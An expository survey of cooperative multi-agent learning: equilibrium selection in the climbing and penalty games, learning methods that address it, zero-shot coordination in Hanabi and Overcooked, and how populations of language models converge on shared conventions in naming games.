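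This outcome is not an equilibrium, because the row agent can raise the payoff to 6 by switching to row 2. The column agent can then raise it to 7 by switching to column 2. After that, the payoff can rise only if both agents switch to their first actions at once, because if only one switches, the payoff is −30. If an agent's partner uses only its first two actions, the agent's own first action is a better reply than its second only when the partner plays its first action more than about 47 per cent of the time. Below that share, the pair is in the basin of attraction of the worse equilibrium.

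Even the steps from 5 to 7 happen only if the agents rarely explore. Suppose the column agent mostly plays column 3 but sometimes tries the other two equally often. Row 2 then earns more than row 3 only if the column agent explores in fewer than 8 per cent of rounds, because row 2 loses 30 whenever the column agent tries column 1. For the column agent's step from 6 to 7, the row agent must explore in fewer than about 5.4 per cent of rounds. But agents that rarely explore are also slow to notice that another action has become better.

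Claus and Boutilier's theorem guarantees that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if they keep trying every action, explore less over time and reduce their learning rate at a suitable pace. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, found that independent Q-learners reached the best payoff, 11, in only 16 per cent of 500 trials, even after the researchers tuned the agents' exploration.

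### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier also studied a game with two equally good outcomes. Both agents get 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third. If one chooses its first action and the other its third, they get a penalty k, which is zero or negative. They get 2 if both choose their second action, and 0 in all other cases.

Against a random partner, the first and third actions earn (10 + k)/3 on average and the second earns 2/3. The second action therefore looks best if k is below −8, although it never earns more than 2. Claus and Boutilier found that larger penalties made the agents less likely to reach 10.

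The result also depends heavily on how quickly exploration declines. Matignon and colleagues set k to −100 and started the temperature at 5,000. When they multiplied it by 0.9 after each round, none of 1,000 trials ended on a best outcome. The share rose to 62 per cent with a multiplier of 0.99 and 97 per cent with 0.997, then fell to 73 per cent with 0.998. At 0.998 the temperature was still about 12 when the trials ended after 3,000 rounds, so the agents were still choosing quite randomly. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs would struggle to find the right setting in advance.

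Agents that use neural networks can also miss the best outcome. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared nine methods over 25 rounds of each game. In the climbing game, their average totals ranged from 170 to 195 out of a possible 275. A pair that always gets 7 earns 175. In the penalty game, all nine earned almost the full 250 when k was 0, but only about 50, or 2 per round, when k was −25 or lower.

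### Why the averages mislead

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to a better one because the worse equilibrium's actions do better when paired with arbitrary actions of the partner. In the climbing game, an agent judges its first action partly by what happens when its partner plays the second action, although a partner that had learned to coordinate on the outcome worth 11 would not play it.

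Matignon and colleagues describe two further difficulties. First, an agent can't tell when another is exploring. An independent learner that receives −30 doesn't know whether its partner tried a random action, changed its policy, or did the same as before in a game with random payoffs. The problem grows with team size. If each agent explores 10 per cent of the time, at least one agent explores in 19 per cent of rounds with two agents and in 65 per cent with ten.

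The second difficulty is non-stationarity. An agent's Q-values go out of date as its partner learns. Joint-action learners have the same problem in another form. After the row agent switches to row 2, the column agent keeps expecting row 3 for many more rounds.

Without these two difficulties, the agents could still miss the best outcome. If an agent knew exactly how a random partner behaved, and the partner never changed, the agent's third action would still have the highest average payoff.

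### Ignoring bad results

One remedy is to judge an action by the best reward it has ever earned. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed this rule, known as distributed or optimistic Q-learning. For a game with a single situation, the update is

Q ← max(Q, r)

While the agents choose at random, both pick the first action in one round out of nine on average. The first time this happens, that action's Q-value rises to 11 for both agents and stays there. Each agent keeps its current choice until another action has a higher Q-value. In the penalty game, both agents receive their first 10 in the same round, so they both keep the actions that produced it.

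This method provably finds the best outcome if nothing in the game is random. But if the middle cell of the climbing game gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7, an optimistic learner soon records 14 for its second action, which is higher than the 11 for its first. In Matignon and colleagues' tests, this change cut the method's success rate from 100 to 7 per cent.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise that uses the ordinary update with two learning rates, α when the reward is at least as high as the Q-value and a smaller β when it is lower. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a Q-value of 0 rises by 1.1 after a reward of 11 but falls by only 0.3 after a reward of −30. With these rates and a random partner, the row agent's Q-values hover around 6.7 for the first action, 4.8 for the second and 4.2 for the third, so the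 best action has the highest value.

Lenient learners start out optimistic and become less so with experience. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has its own temperature T, which falls by 0.5 per cent each time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from a reward that matches or exceeds the action's Q-value, but it learns from a lower one only with probability 1 − exp(−1/(θT)). With the default settings T = 50 and θ = 1, this probability is 2 per cent at first and about 95 per cent after 1,000 uses. By then the partner should have stopped choosing erratically, and the agent can start to average out real randomness in the payoffs.

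Choosing θ, which controls how long the leniency lasts, is difficult. Wei and Luke got the best results with θ at 10 million for the ordinary climbing game, 1,000 when some payoffs were random and 10 when all of them were. A designer therefore needs some idea of how noisy the game is. With all payoffs random, their lenient learner did best of the seven methods they compared, but none solved the game completely.

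The success rates that Matignon and colleagues report for the climbing game show the same trade-off. Each cell has the same average payoff in every version of the game.

| Method | Fixed payoffs | Some payoffs random | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

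The last method sets an action's value between its average reward and its best reward, and moves it closer to the best the more often the best reward recurs. Matignon and colleagues designed it only for games with a single situation, so it can't be used for tasks with many steps.

### Using information about the partner

Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners did little better than independent learners, even though they eventually learn that the first cell is worth 11. To choose an action, a joint-action learner weights the nine values by its predictions about the partner. If it expects the partner to act randomly, it arrives at the same misleading averages as before.

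Claus and Boutilier therefore tried valuing each action halfway between its expected reward and the best reward it could earn with a cooperative partner. In the penalty game with k = −10, this led to a best outcome every time. The climbing game would need a stronger bias, because against a random partner the best reward must get more than two thirds of the weight before both agents favour their first action. Joint-action learning also scales badly. Matignon and colleagues point out that with seven agents and six actions each, independent learners store 42 values per situation, whereas a joint-action learner stores 6⁷, or about 280,000.

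Agents can also learn from a shared critic, a network that takes everyone's actions as input during training and estimates how good they are. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in the climbing game such a critic gives the same updates, on average, as a separate critic for each agent. The shared critic's estimates identify the best cell, but each agent still averages over its partner's current behaviour. Optimism works here too. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that an optimistic version of a standard method scored the full 275 points in the climbing game, while the methods it was compared with scored between 150 and 175.

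### Value decomposition

Value-decomposition methods learn one value for the whole team and build it from a separate value for each agent. After training, each agent can act alone by choosing the action with its own highest value. In VDN (value-decomposition networks), the team value is the sum of the individual ones:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂

This form cannot represent the climbing game. If every cell occurs equally often, its least-squares fit assigns about −9.2 to the cell worth 11 and 8.8 to the cell worth 5, so the agents would choose their third actions.

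QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that combines the individual values more flexibly. The combination must be monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. This guarantees that when each agent chooses its own highest-valued action, together they choose the joint action with the highest estimated team value. But it also means that an agent's ranking of its actions can't depend on what its partner does. In the climbing game, row 1 is better than row 2 if the partner plays column 1, and worse if the partner plays column 2. *QMIX* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that the method can't represent such games exactly.

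In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained QMIX on a game in which both agents get 12 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX estimated the value of the best combination as −12, and the agents would have chosen a combination that gives 0.

Later methods loosened the restriction. Weighted QMIX gives promising combinations more weight when it fits the values. QTRAN learns an extra value function to keep individual and team choices consistent. QPLEX applies the monotonic rule only to the difference between each combination's value and the situation's baseline value. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), QPLEX generally outperformed QMIX on cooperative tasks.

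Hu and colleagues removed the restriction. This didn't help when the agents explored completely at random. When the agents mostly chose their current favourites and explored occasionally, the unrestricted version learned the correct table and found the best combination. Hu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, learning moves away from any solution in which the network has fitted all the payoffs but the agents' favourites don't form the best combination. The proof covers a single situation and starts from a network that has already learned every payoff, so the agents must first have tried the best combination often enough for the network to learn its payoff. The method also beat QMIX on hard StarCraft and football tasks, with an added reward for visiting unfamiliar situations.

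### Teams of language models

Developers increasingly train several language models together on a shared reward, usually with policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it earns more than the agent's current average. Agents trained this way can fall into the same trap. In the climbing game, two agents choosing at random average −3.4, and only the third action beats that average for either agent. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) found relative overgeneralisation in both value-based and policy-gradient methods, and addressed it by first training the agents on easier versions of the reward.

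However, language models don't start from random behaviour. If they tend towards the best joint solution before joint training begins, the averages may favour it from the start. Most of the evidence so far concerns related failures.

One of these is the lazy agent. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined a pair in which one model directed the reasoning and the other carried it out. After joint training, the second model often produced blank steps and left the work to its partner, which led to wrong answers. To measure each model's contribution, the researchers hid individual steps from the later reasoning and recorded how much that reasoning changed. The second model contributed substantially less than the first, and training had created this gap.

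A team of agents can succeed even when one of them is idle. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) applied one training recipe to three games. In one game, the models earned a high reward by dividing the work. In another, they earned a high reward while one model worked and the other did nothing. The models learned to coordinate only where the task required it, so a rising reward did not by itself show that they were working together.

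Agents can also cooperate more without getting a much better result. *TeamGym* (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on the same team payoff. One copy acted as the coordinator and the other as the participants, each of whom held part of the information. On 26 problems based on merger agreements, the trained coordinator questioned every participant and all of them replied, but the average score rose only from 5.12 to 5.58 per cent. The agents may have failed to coordinate, or the models may have been too weak to use the information they gathered.

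Non-stationarity is easier to identify in these systems. *TeamTR* (2026) analyses teams whose members take turns to update. If a later member learns from records made before its teammates changed, it adapts to their old behaviour. This weakens the guarantee on the team's performance by a penalty that grows with the square of the team's size. *TeamTR* collects fresh records before each update and limits how much any member can change at a time, which also improved accuracy in its experiments.

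*JoMoHa* (2026) identifies a risk of positive feedback between a model that writes instructions and tools for a task and a second model that carries out the task. Poor instructions can harm what the second model learns, and as its skill declines, the instructions can become less effective. *JoMoHa* therefore trains both models together on the outcome of the same attempts.

Other developers train only one side, so that the model doesn't have to adapt to another that is also changing. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) kept the opponent fixed in a bargaining task, partly because two models that adapt to each other can settle into a degenerate equilibrium. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), few methods train every language model in a team on the unmodified shared reward. Most either train a planner and freeze the other models, or estimate how much each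 model contributed. Freezing the other models has a drawback, because models trained together collaborate better than models trained separately, according to a 2025 finding by Park and colleagues cited in *Avalon-M1*.

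## Hanabi: trained teams that cannot play with one another

In the climbing game, agents struggled to find the best outcome. Agents that do find it may still fail with a new partner, because many games have several equally good solutions and separate training runs can settle on different ones.

Researchers measure this problem by comparing agents' self-play and cross-play scores. In self-play, agents play with the partners they trained with, often copies of themselves, while in cross-play they play with agents from separate training runs. If the cross-play score is much lower, the agents depend on habits that only their own partners share. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner without practice or discussion beforehand.

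### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a ten-lever game. Two players each pick a lever without communicating and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Suppose two agents train together, and by chance each picks lever four 12 per cent of the time and every other lever slightly less than 10 per cent. Picking lever four then scores 0.12 on average and picking any other lever scores less than 0.10, so both agents learn to pick lever four more often, which raises its average score further. This positive feedback continues until they always pick it and score 1 every time.

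Another pair may settle on lever seven. If separately trained pairs are equally likely to end up on any of the nine 1-point levers, agents from two different pairs match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, which would be the better choice for them even if it were worth only 0.2. But agents in self-play score a tenth of a point more by agreeing on a 1-point lever. Hu and colleagues found that over 30 training runs, self-play agents scored 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

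### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to play each colour in order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card out of order, and scores zero if it loses all three. Otherwise it scores a point for each card played in order, up to 25.

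Hints are scarce, and identifying a card completely usually takes two. A team can use fewer hints by giving them an extra meaning. For example, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a code in which "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Agents discover such codes in self-play because the codes raise the score. Using "red" instead would work equally well, so choosing a code is much like choosing among the nine levers.

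A hint can do harm when two agents use different codes. In one pairing that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Three failed plays reduce the score to zero, so even a partial mismatch between two codes can lose a pair all the points it has earned.

The self-play agents in that work averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 in cross-play. The twelve agents came from four network designs, each trained with three random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a training run, such as the network's initial settings and the cards dealt). Differences between the designs may therefore explain part of the gap.

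Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, changed only the seed. They trained four teams for each group size, and five for the five-player game, with these average scores:

| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

In cross-play, every player came from a different run, so larger groups had more codes to reconcile. The rules, algorithm and settings were the same in every run, so chance determined which code a team adopted. This is path dependence in training, but a random seed affects both the starting network and the events that follow, and these scores do not show which matters more.

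### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes training so that codes based on arbitrary labels no longer pay. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of swapping labels that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In Hanabi, any reshuffling of the five colours is a symmetry. In each training game, each agent then gets its own random reshuffling, so a card that looks blue to one agent may look red to its partner. The agents learn the joint policy π that maximises

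average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, J is the team's score and φ is a random relabelling. If "blue" means "play your first card", the partner sees the intended colour only one time in five, so the code is no longer worth learning. Codes based on numbers can survive, because a 1 and a 2 have different roles in the game.

In the lever game, relabelling can shuffle the nine 1-point levers but always leaves the tenth in place. During training, an agent that chooses a 1-point lever therefore earns 1/9 on average, while one that chooses the tenth earns 0.9. Other-play agents learn to choose the tenth.

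In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. The score reached 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. With that prediction task but without other-play, it was 17.65.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Players kept their points even if they lost all three lives, and they averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent did poorly with people even though it was fairly compatible with other agents, scoring 20.99 with ones that differed from it only in their seed.

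Other-play works only for symmetries that the designer knows about, and it does not prevent every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are shuffled.

### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that doesn't need a list of symmetries. They explain it with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

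In self-play, Alice and Bob learn a code for the light, such as "on" for cat and "off" for dog, and score 10. Other pairs learn the opposite code, so agents from different pairs average zero, scoring 10 half the time and −10 the other half.

An agent trained with off-belief learning interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random, but expects sensible play from then on. Bob therefore learns nothing about the animal from the light. A guess would earn him zero on average, so he declines and takes 0.5. Alice can then expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. If she expected Bob's future moves to be random too, she would expect about −4.8 from removing the barrier and would end the game instead.

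In Hanabi, the agent learns to estimate its own hand from the hints it has received and the cards it can see, assuming that earlier moves were random. During training, it evaluates each move by simulating what happens next with a hand drawn from this estimate instead of its real hand. The sampled hand matches the literal content of the hints but does not reflect any hidden meaning, so private codes bring no benefit.

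The resulting agents use only literal information. Over five seeds, they averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so a team can do quite well in Hanabi without conventions. The procedure can then be repeated, with the new agents replacing the random player as the assumed source of past moves. This brings back some inference in a controlled way, so that an agent can infer, for example, that its partner probably had a reason to point out a particular card. By the fourth level, the agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. When paired with a program that imitated human players, they scored 16.76, compared with 8.55 for other-play agents.

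Hu and colleagues prove that if players take turns, each level has a single solution, whatever the random seed. The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous moves, as in the lever game, unless the designer sets an order for the players' choices. The method also doesn't let agents adapt to an unfamiliar partner during a game, which people often do.

### Human partners in Overcooked

Early evidence with human partners came from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to cook and deliver onion soup in a shared kitchen. Some trained in self-play, some with a population of other agents, and some with a program that imitated people.

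Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the imitation of people scored higher than both other types in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of those types in the other two kitchens.

The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, each agent expected its partner to move in one particular direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people who went the other way. Agents trained with a model that imitated people did better, partly because they could either lead or follow. The gap between the two kinds of agent was smaller with real people than in simulation, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to people learning to work around the agents' habits.

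### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions?

An agent might also fail in cross-play simply because a new partner creates situations it has never encountered, even if their conventions are compatible. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely but did not rule it out.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that much of the cross-play failure in the original Overcooked occurs because agents meet situations they did not see in self-play training. They illustrate this with a variant of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice presses one of several buttons. Each button can light either of two numbered bulbs, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal. Bob could therefore guess correctly with any partner, but self-play agents failed in cross-play because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that its own Alice used.

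Gessler and colleagues tested this explanation in Overcooked. They paired separately trained agents, recorded the situations that arose, and used them as starting points for further self-play. The agents never trained with one another, so they could not develop a shared convention. In one large kitchen, the average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140. In another, the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 61 points to 8.

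Training from a wider range of situations helped much less in OvercookedV2, a new version of the game in which only one cook may know the recipe. In one kitchen, the informed cook can show the recipe to the other by pressing a button, but this incurs a penalty. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by developing private signals, such as placing an ingredient on a particular counter. They averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 in cross-play, as wrong deliveries lose points. The wider training raised the cross-play score only to −17, and it cut the gap by more than half in only one of six new kitchens. Poor cross-play in the original Overcooked was therefore largely an artefact of the benchmark, but incompatible conventions remain a serious problem in games where players have to share information.

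Training with more partners is another possible solution, but the lever game shows why it can fail. If an agent's training partners are spread evenly over the nine 1-point levers, it scores 1/9 on average whichever of these it picks, and nothing from the tenth lever, because none of its partners uses it. Adding partners of the same kind doesn't change this. Hu and colleagues (2020) also tried training a population of agents in Hanabi, but didn't get good cross-play. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen with the button, agents trained with a population scored 46 in cross-play, better than self-play agents, but only 64 with their own partners. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and note that a larger one might help.

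Varying the environment has been more promising. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents in self-play across many environments and found that they worked well with new partners, including people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the environment and the partners, and outperformed earlier methods in tests that included 73 human participants. But the later tests used kitchens from the original Overcooked, where unfamiliar situations cause much of the difficulty, so they are weaker evidence that variety can help partners who have learned incompatible conventions.

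Researchers usually measure cross-play by pairing agents that come from the same code. For at least one method and game, this was also a good guide to whether independent developers' agents would work together. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 implementations of other-play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones.

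### Closing the gap between training runs

Forkel and colleagues nearly eliminated the cross-play gap in Hanabi with a simple change to ordinary self-play. Many learning algorithms include a small bonus for keeping choices random, so that agents keep exploring. The researchers raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, and after training they had the agents always take their preferred action. The two-player cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48.

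Forkel and colleagues explain the effect with a game that has two risky options and a safe one. Two agents get 2 points if they choose the same risky option, −2 if they choose different risky options, and 1 if either chooses the safe option. When the bonus for randomness has a small weight, each run settles on one of the risky options, and agents from different runs often choose different ones. Once the weight passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, the agents in every run learn to prefer the safe option. The extra randomness leaves only one attractor, so the starting point no longer matters. They prove that such a threshold exists in every game of this general type, for an idealised form of learning with a table of probabilities and exact updates.

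The one remaining attractor may be a poor one, though. In the cat-and-dog game, suppose the penalty for removing the barrier is 8 points instead of 5. Removing it still earns 2 points if Bob guesses correctly, compared with 1 for ending the game. But with enough randomness to prevent private codes, Bob makes so many mistakes that Alice learns to end the game instead. In Yokai, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

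### Language models as partners

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that the large amount of knowledge language models share often didn't help them choose the same convention. In one round of the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for cat, and GPT-5.2 interpreted it as dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its own choice as the usual or natural one. When GPT-5.2 learned that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier in only about 5 per cent of games, down from about 75 per cent. In the rest of those games it turned the light on for both cats and dogs, so its partner couldn't work out from the light which animal it had seen.

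Describing a game in words can also give agents competing reasons for their choices. In a version of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another had a big red arrow on it. The models could have coordinated on either, but they did not consistently choose the same one. Hayler and colleagues improved coordination by instructing all the agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. The agents then consistently removed the barrier in the cat-and-dog game. In other games, the instruction made them too cautious, and they passed up chances to establish a useful convention as they played.

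Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, got much better results with newer models and a different procedure. They asked each model to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The model had up to two hours to test and revise its program in self-play. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen where self-play agents had scored −55 in cross-play, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 137, almost the same as when they played with copies of themselves. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

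Hanabi was harder. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with two kinds of human-like partner. The first were bots trained on human games, from the benchmark in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). The second was a bot that follows conventions written by human players. The table gives average two-player scores.

| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot with written conventions |
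|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Extra randomness made separate runs compatible with one another but brought little or no improvement with human-like partners. A method may lead every run to the same convention, but that convention may not be one that people use. Claude Fable 5.1 did much better with the last bot after reading a description of its conventions. The hybrid approach trained a neural network in self-play while rewarding it for imitating a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the same description.

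The models may have known something about these games from their training data, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, and the models' programs also did well in two new kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed. Shared general knowledge may still have helped the models make compatible choices, and the experiments do not measure how much.

When Chirra and colleagues instead asked the models for the highest possible self-play score, the more capable ones wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores.

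## The naming game: how groups of language models settle on a word

Separately trained Hanabi teams end up with different codes because they never play together. When agents meet, even just two at a time, the whole group can come to share a code that nobody chose for it. Researchers study this with the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995. The word the group settles on is a convention, one of several equally workable choices that the group shares because everyone expects the others to use it.

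### The classical game

In the standard version, which Andrea Baronchelli and others analysed in 2006, agents have to agree on a name for an object. Each agent starts with an empty list of words. At each step, two randomly chosen agents meet, one as speaker and one as listener. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the word isn't on the listener's list, the listener adds it. If it is, both agents delete all their other words.

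Suppose agent A invents "blip" and says it to B, and C invents "zorp" and says it to D. A then meets D and says "blip", so D's list now holds both words. D then speaks to B. If D says "blip", B already knows it, so both keep only that word, and only C still has "zorp". If D says "zorp", B adds it to its list, and neither word is ahead. The agents have no reason to prefer either word, so which one wins depends on chance.

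*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer et al., 2026) describes three stages. The agents' lists first fill with different words, then begin to overlap, and finally one word quickly displaces the rest. The number of interactions needed to reach consensus grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents. Ten times as many agents therefore need about 32 times as many interactions, or about three times as many per agent.

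De Nobili and colleagues also replaced the listener's check with a small language model, which was given the listener's list and the new word and answered yes or no. The model can fail to recognise a word on the list, or it can accept an unfamiliar word and discard the list. If p is the chance of a yes to a familiar word and q the chance of a yes to an unfamiliar one, their analysis shows that a group with two words left moves towards consensus when 3p − 2q is greater than 1. A listener that never accepts unfamiliar words therefore only needs to recognise familiar ones more than a third of the time.

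The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected the speed of consensus differently in each model. Llama 3.1 8B was slower at high temperatures because it accepted more unfamiliar words. Phi-3 14B was slowest at the lowest temperature, where its agents had collected about 30 words each and still hadn't agreed after 175,000 interactions. The prompt asked whether to add the word to the list, so a model could sensibly answer "no" if the word was already there. Some of the answers counted as mistakes may therefore come from the prompt's wording, which De Nobili and colleagues did not vary.

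### Twenty-four copies of one model

The best-known experiment with language models, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), uses different rules. Each group had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each named one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

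Each agent's prompt included a record of its last five interactions, with the letters both players chose and the points they received. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a group. The agents therefore had no information about the whole group and no reward for agreeing with it. Agents that see everyone's opinions behave differently, and the next section covers them.

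Groups of all four models agreed on a letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups did so by about round 15, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. The length of a round is proportional to the size of the group. At first several letters were about equally popular, and then one quickly took over. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 needed about the same number of rounds, and groups still agreed when they could choose from all 26 letters.

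*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve later models, and every model that reached consensus did so 2 to 28 times faster than agents in the classical game.

### How unbiased agents make a biased group

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, although equivalent letters should win equally often. The favourites differed between models. The agents' individual preferences explain part of this. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, most picked A on their first move, and every group settled on A. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference among the ten letters when tested alone, and their groups still favoured some of them. This is collective bias, in which a group prefers one of several equivalent options more strongly than its members do when tested alone.

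To find its source, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recorded what a Llama 3.1 agent did after each possible history. On its first move, the agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from even odds. After one interaction, it nearly always kept its letter if the two had matched and switched to its partner's letter if they had not. Averaged over the four possible outcomes of that interaction, it chose M 48.7 per cent of the time, which still showed no clear preference.

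The bias appears on the third move. The table pairs each of four likely histories with its mirror image, with Q and M swapped. "Q–M" means the agent chose Q and its partner chose M.

| History | Chooses M next | Mirror image | Chooses Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 84.8% | Q–M, then M–Q | 45.1% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 84.1% |
| Q–M, then M–M | 100.0% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 99.6% |
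| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 98.9% |

The two percentages in each row would be equal if the model treated the letters alike, but the percentage for M is higher in every row. The eight histories are about equally likely, so the agent's overall chance of choosing M on its third move is 56.3 per cent. Nearly four fifths of the excess over 50 per cent comes from the first row, where the agent has tried each letter once and failed both times. It is then much more likely to go back to M than to Q.

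From here, positive feedback favours M. Agents choose it slightly more often, so they match on it more often, which makes them keep choosing it. All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. Testing the model only on its first two moves would have shown no bias, or a slight bias towards the other letter.

The bias also appeared when these letters were replaced with random six-character strings for which the model had almost no initial preference, when the prompts were reworded, and in a version of Llama 3.1 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

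### Overturning a convention

Once a group has a convention, a minority of agents that always use another word can overturn it if the minority reaches a critical mass. Theoretical models put this critical mass at between 10 and 40 per cent of the population, depending on their assumptions.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured the tipping point in groups of people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. After each group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on a different one.

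In the five groups where confederates made up 21 per cent or less, an average of 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five where they made up 25 per cent or more, at least 72 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate was enough for the new name to take over.

A minority well below half can succeed because people judge from a small sample. Suppose each person uses whichever name most of their last 12 partners used. If 15 per cent of the group insist on the new name, the chance that most of someone's last 12 partners used it is about 1 in 1,500. If 25 per cent insist, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name more common in other people's samples, so more people can then switch. Centola and colleagues used a model of this kind, with a memory of about 12 interactions fitted to their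 participants' behaviour, and it predicted a critical mass of 24.3 per cent in large groups. They stress that 25 per cent is not universal, since the critical mass in their model rises with memory length, although it stays below half.

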